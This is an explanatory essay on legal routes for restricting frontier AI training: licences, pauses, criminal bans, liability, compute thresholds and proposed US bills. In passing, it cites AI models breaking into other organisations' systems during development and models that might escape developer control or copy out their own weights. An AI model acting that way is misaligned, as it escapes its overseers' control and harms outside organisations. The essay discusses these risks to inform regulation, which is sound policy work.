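# Can the law stop the training of very large AI models? Licensing, pauses, criminal bans and liability

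## The four legal routes and what each one restricts

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Governments have four legal routes for restricting this work. They can require a licence, order a pause, make the work a crime, or make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Whether any of these can stop a company from training a model, rather than from selling it afterwards, depends mostly on the stage of development or sale at which the law applies.

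### How developers make and use a frontier model

Developers start by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process this data for weeks or months. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, which are called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for good answers. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, content filters and web access, to make a usable product.

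Deployment means making the model available for use. In internal deployment, only the developer's own staff and systems use the model. A company can also sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, and can later cut off that access. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator's power to order the model's withdrawal then has little effect. Export, the movement of chips, weights or technical knowledge across a border, can happen at almost any point in this sequence.

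Training is an attractive target for a law because a large run needs a great many chips, and stopping it leaves no weights to leak. But restricting training runs gives less control over AI capabilities than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. It also describes distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have made highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it spreads frontier capabilities without directly advancing them. A law that stopped the largest runs would therefore still affect frontier development, but it would do much less to restrict developers a few steps behind.

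### Most existing laws attach to release

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the treatment of models that never leave their developer under the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders. In both state laws, "deploy" means making a frontier model available to a third party. In the federal bill, it means giving access outside the developer's custody, so the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment does not cover a model that stays in-house.

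The state laws require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, but developers do not need anyone's approval to continue that use.

It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside the company that built them. The Act covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, which can include supply "for own use". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, treats "own use" as a reasonable description of deployment inside an AI company. But the Act's scope clause mentions general-purpose *models*, unlike finished systems, only in connection with placing them on the market. An explanatory recital helps by stating that when a provider builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Kwon and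 Casper think that most internal models in serious use would come within the Act this way. Regulators and courts have yet to test this, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) ranks the question of internal deployment among the most challenging that the Act raises. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must also assess and reduce risks during development, but the code does not require them to get permission to train.

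Kwon and Casper trace the focus on release to product law. Legislators have assumed that development ends before deployment begins, that danger comes from outside users, and that the time to check a product is therefore when it enters the market. Other dangerous industries are regulated differently. US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must file trial protocols before they test a drug on people.

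The assumption fits frontier AI badly. Developers often run internal models with fewer safeguards and with access to the company's own code. They also use these models to build the next one. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has said that its model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A law that applies only once a model is released does not restrict any of this internal use.

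### Licence, pause, prohibition and liability

A **licence** is official permission that the law requires before a training run, a release or an export. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a company must demonstrate safety, through testing and analysis, before it may go ahead. Approval can be required before training, before the release of weights, or before paid access. The paper draws on three American precedents. The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The drug regulator oversees a product from preclinical research until after it goes on sale. The nuclear regulator requires a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. A licence to train a model would correspond to the construction permit, and a licence to release it to the operating licence.

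A **pause**, or moratorium, halts an otherwise lawful activity until a set date or until a condition is met. That activity can be something other than training. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill in the US Senate, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, but a company with enough chips already running could continue training. The pause would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, so it is partly a way to get a licensing system.

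A **criminal prohibition** is a ban with no built-in end, and people or companies who break it face punishment. A prosecutor must normally prove mens rea, the state of mind that the crime requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. **Liability** is a duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, the developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took reasonable care.

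| Route | When it acts | Whom it binds | What someone must show first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Before the activity starts | The company that wants to train, release or export | The applicant must show that it meets the safety standard |
| Pause | For as long as the halt lasts | Everyone who carries on the halted activity | A legislature need show nothing about any one model; an agency must make the findings that its statute requires |
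| Criminal prohibition | The ban applies in advance; punishment follows a breach | The people and companies who do the forbidden thing | The prosecutor must prove the act and the state of mind beyond reasonable doubt |
| Liability | After harm | The developer, towards those it has harmed | The claimant must prove harm and its cause and, under negligence, a lack of reasonable care |

Lawyers call rules that apply before harm occurs ex ante, and rules that apply afterwards ex post. Licences and pauses are ex ante, and liability is ex post. Criminal prohibition has features of both, because a legislature can forbid a training run even if it has hurt nobody, but prosecution usually begins only after someone has started the run.

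The last column of the table probably matters more than the timing. Tests of a model before release do not reliably predict what it will do in the world, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Whoever has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous will therefore often fail. Under a licensing regime, a company that cannot prove safety cannot go ahead with the training run, whereas in a criminal trial the defendant goes free if the prosecutor cannot prove danger. Legislators can make the prosecutor's task easier by defining the crime by something measurable, such as the amount of computation in the run, but the law would then also ban some harmless models.

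Unlike the other three routes, liability doesn't forbid anything. A developer that expects to pay damages if its model causes a disaster may well decide against a training run, but no court will award damages for a model that hasn't harmed anyone yet.

Legislators can also combine the routes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause, federal approval before deployment and prison terms (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press).

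### "Criminalising AI" means punishing people and companies

In the bills now before legislators, "criminalising AI" means punishing people and organisations, though the phrase can suggest that the machine would stand trial. The penalties in the Sanders bill, for instance, fall on "any person or entity" that breaks or evades its rules, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

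Some legal scholars have seriously considered making the AI system itself a criminal defendant. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, included this as the last of three models of criminal liability. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, made the strongest case they could for it, using harms for which no identifiable person is to blame. They still concluded that modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability, would address the problem with fewer drawbacks. Neither proposal would restrict training, because a system has to exist and do something before a court can convict it, and penalties such as deactivation or reprogramming apply to a model that has already been trained.

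### From an open letter to bills and orders

Public argument about halting training took off in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs did not act quickly. The letter had no legal force, and the labs did not stop. It asked for a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time.

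The pause received the most press coverage, but the letter also called for new regulators, a certification system, tracking of large amounts of computing power, and liability for harm. It outlined three of the four routes, leaving out criminal punishment.

The first binding rules were milder. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and later that year California's governor signed SB 53 and New York's signed the RAISE Act. Campaigners shifted towards demanding a ban. In a second statement from the Future of Life Institute, also in 2025, more than 134,000 people called for a prohibition on superintelligence (roughly, AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks) until the public accepts it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

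In 2026 these demands became draft laws. Sanders introduced his data-centre bill on 25 March, and the opening findings of the Senate bill quote the 2023 letter at length. In June the US government issued an order against Anthropic under existing powers. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their superintelligence ban. The same month, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Parliament with a similar aim, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted.

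Neither September bill is likely to pass. The American one has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that such bills very rarely become law.

### An invented case: Company A

Company A, an imaginary developer, plans to train a model in California with one trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on 80 trillion tokens (word fragments). For the first six months after training, it will use the model only internally.

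A licensing rule or a pause could stop this run only if it applied to training itself and took effect before the run ended. A law that applied only from release would leave Company A free to train the model and use it for half a year, including to help design its successor. During those months, nobody could bring a liability claim unless the model harmed someone, for example by breaking into another company's computers.

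## Compute thresholds: how a law decides which models it covers

Legislators who want to regulate training must define which training runs a law covers before the models exist, when no one can test what they will do. Most use training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties or a prohibition apply.

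### Estimating the size of a run in advance

Anyone who knows a model's planned design can estimate its training compute with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and this takes about four more. Company A plans a trillion parameters and 80 trillion tokens, so:

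C ≈ 6 × 10¹² × 8 × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

N should include only the parameters used to process each token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. The calculation above assumes that Company A's model uses all its parameters for every token. If it used a tenth of them, the run would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a tenfold difference can decide whether a law applies. The formula also leaves out post-training, so the true total will be somewhat higher.

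A regulator can check the estimate against the speed of the hardware. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), some regulatory proposals also set limits on the speed of a data centre, such as 10²⁰ operations per second. A data centre of that speed would take about 56 days to complete Company A's run at full capacity, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach full capacity.

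The case for using this number as a legal trigger is practical. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, when it may already have done harm or been stolen. Belfield also expected that only five to ten of the biggest companies would need regulating, since few others could afford a frontier run, and that each would do one only once or twice a year.

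### The thresholds in current laws and drafts

American lawmakers usually take their compute threshold from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that US bills often combine a high threshold with a test of cost or revenue. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, follows this pattern. The EU chose a lower threshold, and its regulators can also designate smaller models.

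California's SB 27, a December 2026 bill, uses the European figure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but have doubts about its threshold. The lowest limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

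| Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Status | Legal effect of crossing the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | The run needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | The same draft | Proposal | The treaty forbids the run |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | In force | The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission |
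| 10²⁵ | California SB 27 | Bill | A very large developer must wait before it uses the model for its own frontier AI research |
| 10²⁶ | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | The developer had to report its training plans, security measures and test results |
| 10²⁶ | California SB 53 | In force | The developer has transparency duties, with further duties if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| 10²⁶ | FRONTIER Act | Bill | A developer that also passes revenue and spending tests must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor |

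The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, prints its threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, though the drafters presumably meant 10²⁶. The bill counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification. SB 53 has a similar rule. A recital to the EU AI Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data.

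Developers disclose too little for outsiders to count exactly how many models exceed each threshold, and Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some notable models. The available figures still show that the choice of threshold matters. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Belfield's figures, twice the EU threshold. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's presumption would not cover them, but the treaty draft would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale.

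Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the count includes post-training. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Still, a legal duty that applies to each model above 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover many of the models that one of the leading developers released in 2026.

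### A filter triggers duties, and a ceiling forbids

Some compute thresholds are filters, which identify the models whose developers must do something, such as file a report or write a safety plan. Others are ceilings, above which a training run is unlawful. Every enacted law in the table uses a filter. Only the treaty draft sets a ceiling, and it also requires a licence for runs in a band below that ceiling. SB 27 also uses a filter, though a burdensome one, because it would limit what developers may do with a model above the threshold but would not stop them from training it.

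Misclassifying a model does more harm under a ceiling than under a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but a ceiling that catches one prevents it from being built. If a filter misses a dangerous model, the regulator may have another way to reach it, as the European Commission does through designation, while a dangerous model below a ceiling may face no restriction at all. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much compute a training run would need to produce dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They therefore chose a cap below the compute used to train models that anyone can already download.

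The two uses also require the threshold to move in opposite directions over time, so a single number can't serve both for long. Belfield said the 10²⁶ threshold should rise so that it continues to cover only a few models at the frontier. But a ceiling meant to guard against a fixed level of danger has to fall, because developers will need less and less compute to reach that level.

### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

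The argument for compute thresholds depends on three claims: regulators can measure compute, few firms train models above the threshold, and models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous.

Measuring compute is the smallest problem with thresholds, though a badly drafted law can still get it wrong. SB 27 lets each developer choose how to count its operations. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies will choose the method that gives the smallest reported research share, and that those with a wider mix of chips will be better able to do so. A regulator could prevent much of this by prescribing one method for all developers. Any fixed threshold will also encourage some developers to plan training runs just below it.

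A fixed compute threshold is likely to cover more firms as training runs grow. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic was promoting a draft federal bill in October 2026. The investor David Sacks objected that the bill's 10²⁵ threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The word "eventually" is fair, because the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that the compute of leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose runs used a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about a year and a half. This is a reason to raise a threshold that serves as a filter, or to add a size test, but it has little force against a ceiling, which is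 meant to stop everyone.

The claim that compute tracks danger is the hardest to defend, although there is good evidence that scale drives capability. The same Epoch AI article attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) modelled the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete as growing at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. Its data are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI's compute and its models' task length both rose exponentially from 2018 to 2025, as did many other things in AI. The study also counted all of OpenAI's research compute, including experiments, whereas a legal threshold applies to the compute used for one model.

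### More efficient algorithms

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the same model would drop below the EU's threshold within a year. With a range that wide, no legislature could write a sensible schedule for lowering the threshold into a statute. Progress can also come in jumps. The treaty draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute about sevenfold on its own.

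New data from OpenAI suggest that its models' pretraining loss began falling faster in 2026, but it is hard to tell how much of the change came from efficiency. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the results. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

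That does not mean that compute thresholds now go out of date seven times as fast, because loss also falls when developers use more compute, which a threshold does capture. gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and resumed scaling. If so, part of the drop came from larger runs and part from a research backlog that cannot recur every year. OpenAI also acknowledged that the sample was small.

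Anthropic's disclosure is more direct evidence of erosion. If the training compute of leading models had kept growing at Epoch AI's rate after GPT-4, it would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used 10²⁶ FLOP or less, and some of them still advanced the frontier.

Small runs may catch up more slowly than these rates imply, because many innovations help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrated this with invented numbers in which a technique might give a fourfold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP but only a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰. A company that measures its efficiency at the frontier would then overstate the progress available to someone using far less compute. This effect would slow the weakening of a very low ceiling, such as 10²⁴, more than that of the American filters, which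 sit where the gains are largest. A low ceiling would still eventually stop working, so the treaty draft also restricts research on algorithms.

### Compute spent after pretraining

Much recent progress has come after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. It attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025.

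This is a serious problem for a law that counts only the original training run, but a much smaller one for SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which also count reinforcement learning. Under those rules, a developer gains nothing by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning unless the reinforcement learning uses it more efficiently.

None of the thresholds in the table counts the compute a finished model uses when it runs. Reasoning models improve their answers by working on a question for longer, which uses compute after training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time developers began using more compute at run time, doing more reinforcement learning and training models to reason in text. These changes arrived within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Barnett thinks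 governments may have to monitor the running of models if extra run-time compute can make them dangerous. He adds that the problem may be limited, because anyone who needs enormous amounts of compute for this would probably need a large data centre, where inspectors could already be watching.

### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, weakens thresholds in a different way. None of the laws or bills in the table clearly adds the large amount of compute used to train the stronger model to the new model's total. The EU recital on synthetic data would count the compute used to generate the answers, but that amount is tiny in comparison. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model, but a new model trained on the old one's answers is not obviously a modification of it.

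How much this matters depends on whether the law uses a filter or a ceiling. Under a filter, or a ceiling in only one country, developers can keep building strong models that others can copy cheaply. A worldwide ceiling would stop the supply of new models to copy, but developers could still distil the models that existed when it took effect, the strongest of which are well above Scher's cap.

### Tests of revenue, capability and loss

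Thresholds based on revenue and spending are easy to check against a company's accounts, and they exempt universities and small firms. The FRONTIER Act places its main duties on developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A higher threshold, for independent assessments, is set at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Developers must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions, so a new laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would fall below both thresholds even if it trained the world's most capable model. SB 27 avoids this problem by testing only research spending, which must exceed $1 billion over the past year. But it counts only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Lifland and colleagues fear that companies could stay below the threshold by doing their research with smaller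 models.

Capability tests try to measure what legislators care about, and some draft criminal bans define forbidden systems by what they can do. But a capability test usually comes too late to trigger a rule on training, because there must already be a model to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers cannot detect unknown ones. They would instead use capability tests to adjust the compute threshold. When a model matched the previous best results with less compute, the regulator would lower the threshold, with a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

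Pretraining loss is somewhere between the two. A developer can forecast it before a run and watch it during the run, and it reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a common measure for AI developers. It suggests that each company commit to limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached a set milestone.

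His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, as Lorica reports from Anthropic's post. A more basic difficulty for regulators is that loss scores vary with the test data and with how a model splits text into tokens, so Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that they can easily be compared between companies. A legal limit would need a shared test set that no developer had trained on. Nobody has written such a limit into law, and compute, despite its faults, is easier to define in a statute.

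Legislators could also regulate how a company uses its compute instead of classifying individual models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's total compute that it may spend on making AI more capable, with independent auditors checking the figures. More efficient algorithms would still speed up the permitted research, but the company could not evade the cap by splitting its work among smaller models. SB 27 contains a cap of this kind but exempts models below 10²⁵ FLOP, which may again leave capable models uncovered. Lifland and colleagues want that exemption removed or revised. They think a newly trained model below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that the bill's waiting period would leave available for research.

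### Thresholds that an agency can change

Any fixed threshold goes out of date, but a law can let an agency change it. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can update the threshold and add new benchmarks by delegated act, without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to advise on such changes.

The FRONTIER Act gives an official at the Commerce Department a narrower power. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them, but may not lower them. Yet the bill also tells the official to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the thresholds. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold in the two years between reviews, and the official could do nothing about models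 that had fallen below the thresholds. A power only to raise thresholds makes sense if the aim is to keep small companies outside the law, but it would be useless for maintaining a ceiling.

### Company A's planned run

Company A's run uses 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is nearly five times the American threshold, 48 times the EU's and 480 times the treaty draft's cap. Only the treaty draft would forbid it. If the model were a mixture of experts that used a tenth of its parameters for each token, pretraining would fall below SB 53's threshold, and the law would not apply to Company A for this model unless post-training made up the difference. Even with the larger design, a rival could match the model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP about a year and a half later if efficiency tripled each year.

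## Licensing: requiring approval before a model is trained or released

A compute threshold only identifies which training runs a law covers. Under a licensing law, the developer of a covered run would need an official's permission to go ahead, and the official could refuse.

That power to refuse separates a licence from three weaker duties. Under registration, a company or model goes on an official list; under notification, the company tells a regulator what it is about to do; and under disclosure, it publishes information such as a safety plan. Once a company has met any of these duties, it can go ahead even if the regulator objects. Biden's revoked executive order required notification, and California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law.

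A rule is a licence, whatever it is called, if the company has to wait until the agency approves. If the company can go ahead unless the agency stops it, the agency has only a veto, and an overworked agency will let models through by default.

American politicians have talked about licensing more often than they have proposed it. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said future models should be released to the public only after they have been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June encourages developers to give the government early access, but expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act relies on private audits after training and gives no agency a veto, according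 to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would forbid anyone to deploy a model above 10²⁶ operations without complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme, though this would be a requirement to take part in tests rather than to pass them.

In New York, *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023), published on the State Senate's website, would enact an "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act" for high-risk systems. The reintroduced version, on the same site, defines advanced AI as any software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence". That definition covers a chess program, so excluding ordinary software would depend almost entirely on how "high-risk" is defined.

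### The steps of an approval regime

Under a full regime, the developer would first tell the regulator who is planning a training run, where, and with how much compute. A dishonest developer could keep quiet, so Belfield suggests that auditors also receive usage reports from the largest data centres. In one proposed method, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation.

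The developer then submits a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators already write these. For a training run, Belfield would include the expected capabilities and risks, the security measures and the testing plans. Outside assessors could comment on the safety case before the regulator decides whether to permit the run. Regulators similarly pre-approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

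Before training, the regulator has to judge a model that does not yet exist, so the decision rests on a forecast. A sensible permit would also set out what the developer must do if the forecast is wrong, such as halting the run if the model becomes more capable than expected.

The developer and independent evaluators then test the model during and after training. The evaluators may need access to the weights. The regulator uses the results to decide whether to permit release, and it can first require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. After release, the developer monitors the model and reports incidents, and the regulator can revoke the licence if new evidence suggests the model is unsafe.

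Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator has to decide correctly the first time whether to allow publication. The sequence also leaves out internal deployment. Permission to train a model does not necessarily include permission to deploy it internally, and if the law doesn't address this, the developer will probably be free to decide.

### Where the aviation, drug and nuclear analogies fail

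Mark and Scher use the nuclear construction permit as the precedent for requiring permission to train a model. They also borrow the requirement that reactors include features to prevent accidents. For AI, these features would include keeping a system off outside networks and stopping anyone, or the model itself, from copying the weights out.

A half-built reactor has no fuel in it and cannot melt down, but a half-trained model can already act. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants developers to warn other organisations when a model breaks into their systems "during development or evaluation". Engineers can also calculate fairly well how a reactor will behave before anyone builds it. No comparable calculation exists for a model's dangerous capabilities, so permission to train would rest on much weaker evidence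 than a reactor's construction permit does.

Licensing proposals take the idea of testing in stages from drug regulation. Drug trials work because patients later receive the same substance that was tested, and because the manufacturer seeks approval for particular uses. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and developers keep changing it by training it further or connecting it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Requiring approval for every change would produce more applications than the agency could handle, but requiring it for only a few could soon leave the model in use quite different from the one approved.

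Aviation requires a separate approval for manufacturing, which has little use in software because every copy of a model is identical. Aviation certification is still attractive because its standards are detailed and engineers trust them. But the industry learned many of those standards from crashes, and a regulator trying to prevent the first AI catastrophe cannot learn that way. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration itself in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

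### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

U.S. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four colleagues, including Democrats, proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cybersecurity.

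Before deployment, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the Office, submit the results and give written notice. The Office could then have opened a review, which it would have had to finish within 90 days. If it found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, it could have prohibited deployment. The Office would first have estimated a person's ability to create such a threat without a frontier model, and the evaluation would have measured how much the model added to that ability.

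Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and other breaches carried fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer denied approval could ask for another review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

S. 5616 would have required developers to notify the agency and given the agency a veto, but if the agency did nothing, the developer could have gone ahead. Reviews were optional, and the text did not expressly require developers to wait for one. The Secretary could have set timelines by regulation, which might have closed this gap. Without such timelines, a developer could have published a model's weights the day after giving notice, and a prohibition two months later would have been almost useless.

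The bill also could not stop a training run, because it defined deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. It required developers to follow government standards on security and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), and these standards extended to training. But the bill covered a model only if it was "accessible to users in the United States", which an unfinished model is not, unless the developer's own staff count as users. The bill also barred the Office from requiring tests for any risk outside its list. A model that might escape its developer's control would have passed unless that danger also fell under a listed risk, such as cyber risk.

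Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and it never left the committee.

### The Center for AI Policy's permits

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a much more demanding design, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, as a model bill for legislators to take up. The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four tiers. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through it section by section.

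Systems in the lowest tier, initially those below 10²⁴ FLOP, faced no restrictions. A developer training a system at or above 10²⁴ FLOP had to register its training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any specified benchmark, the developer had to stop training and report it, because the system now belonged in the high-concern tier. That tier also included any system at or near the frontier. The agency would define a still higher tier within 12 months and set the conditions for deploying systems in it within 30 months. It was to consider, among other things, whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably do what people intend. thezvi thinks no such system could currently qualify, so the top tier would in effect have been a ban.

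High-concern systems needed four separate permits:

- a hardware permit for a particular collection of chips;
- a training permit for a particular system, with a new application if the developer wanted to add features;
- a permit to possess a particular set of weights;
- a deployment permit for a particular version and a particular set of users.

The weights permit matters because a developer would have needed it even to keep a high-concern model solely for its own use.

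Panels of three randomly chosen officials, helped by private technical evaluators, would have scored each application against published criteria and decided it within 60 days. The criteria for training a model included the developer's explanation of why the intended capabilities were safe, its theory of how capabilities would develop, its compute budget and its protection against the model escaping. The panel could have imposed conditions such as outside audits or insurance. For low-risk uses, such as weather forecasting, developers would have filled in a form of less than two pages.

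Training after a refusal, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions or ignoring an emergency order was a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. thezvi disliked that a developer expecting a refusal would have risked less by never applying.

The bill would also have let the President declare an AI-related national security emergency and then suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium for up to a year, or longer with Congress's agreement. Only these powers could have stopped a training run with a valid permit at short notice. They were also the part of the bill most open to abuse, because the President would have decided what counted as an emergency.

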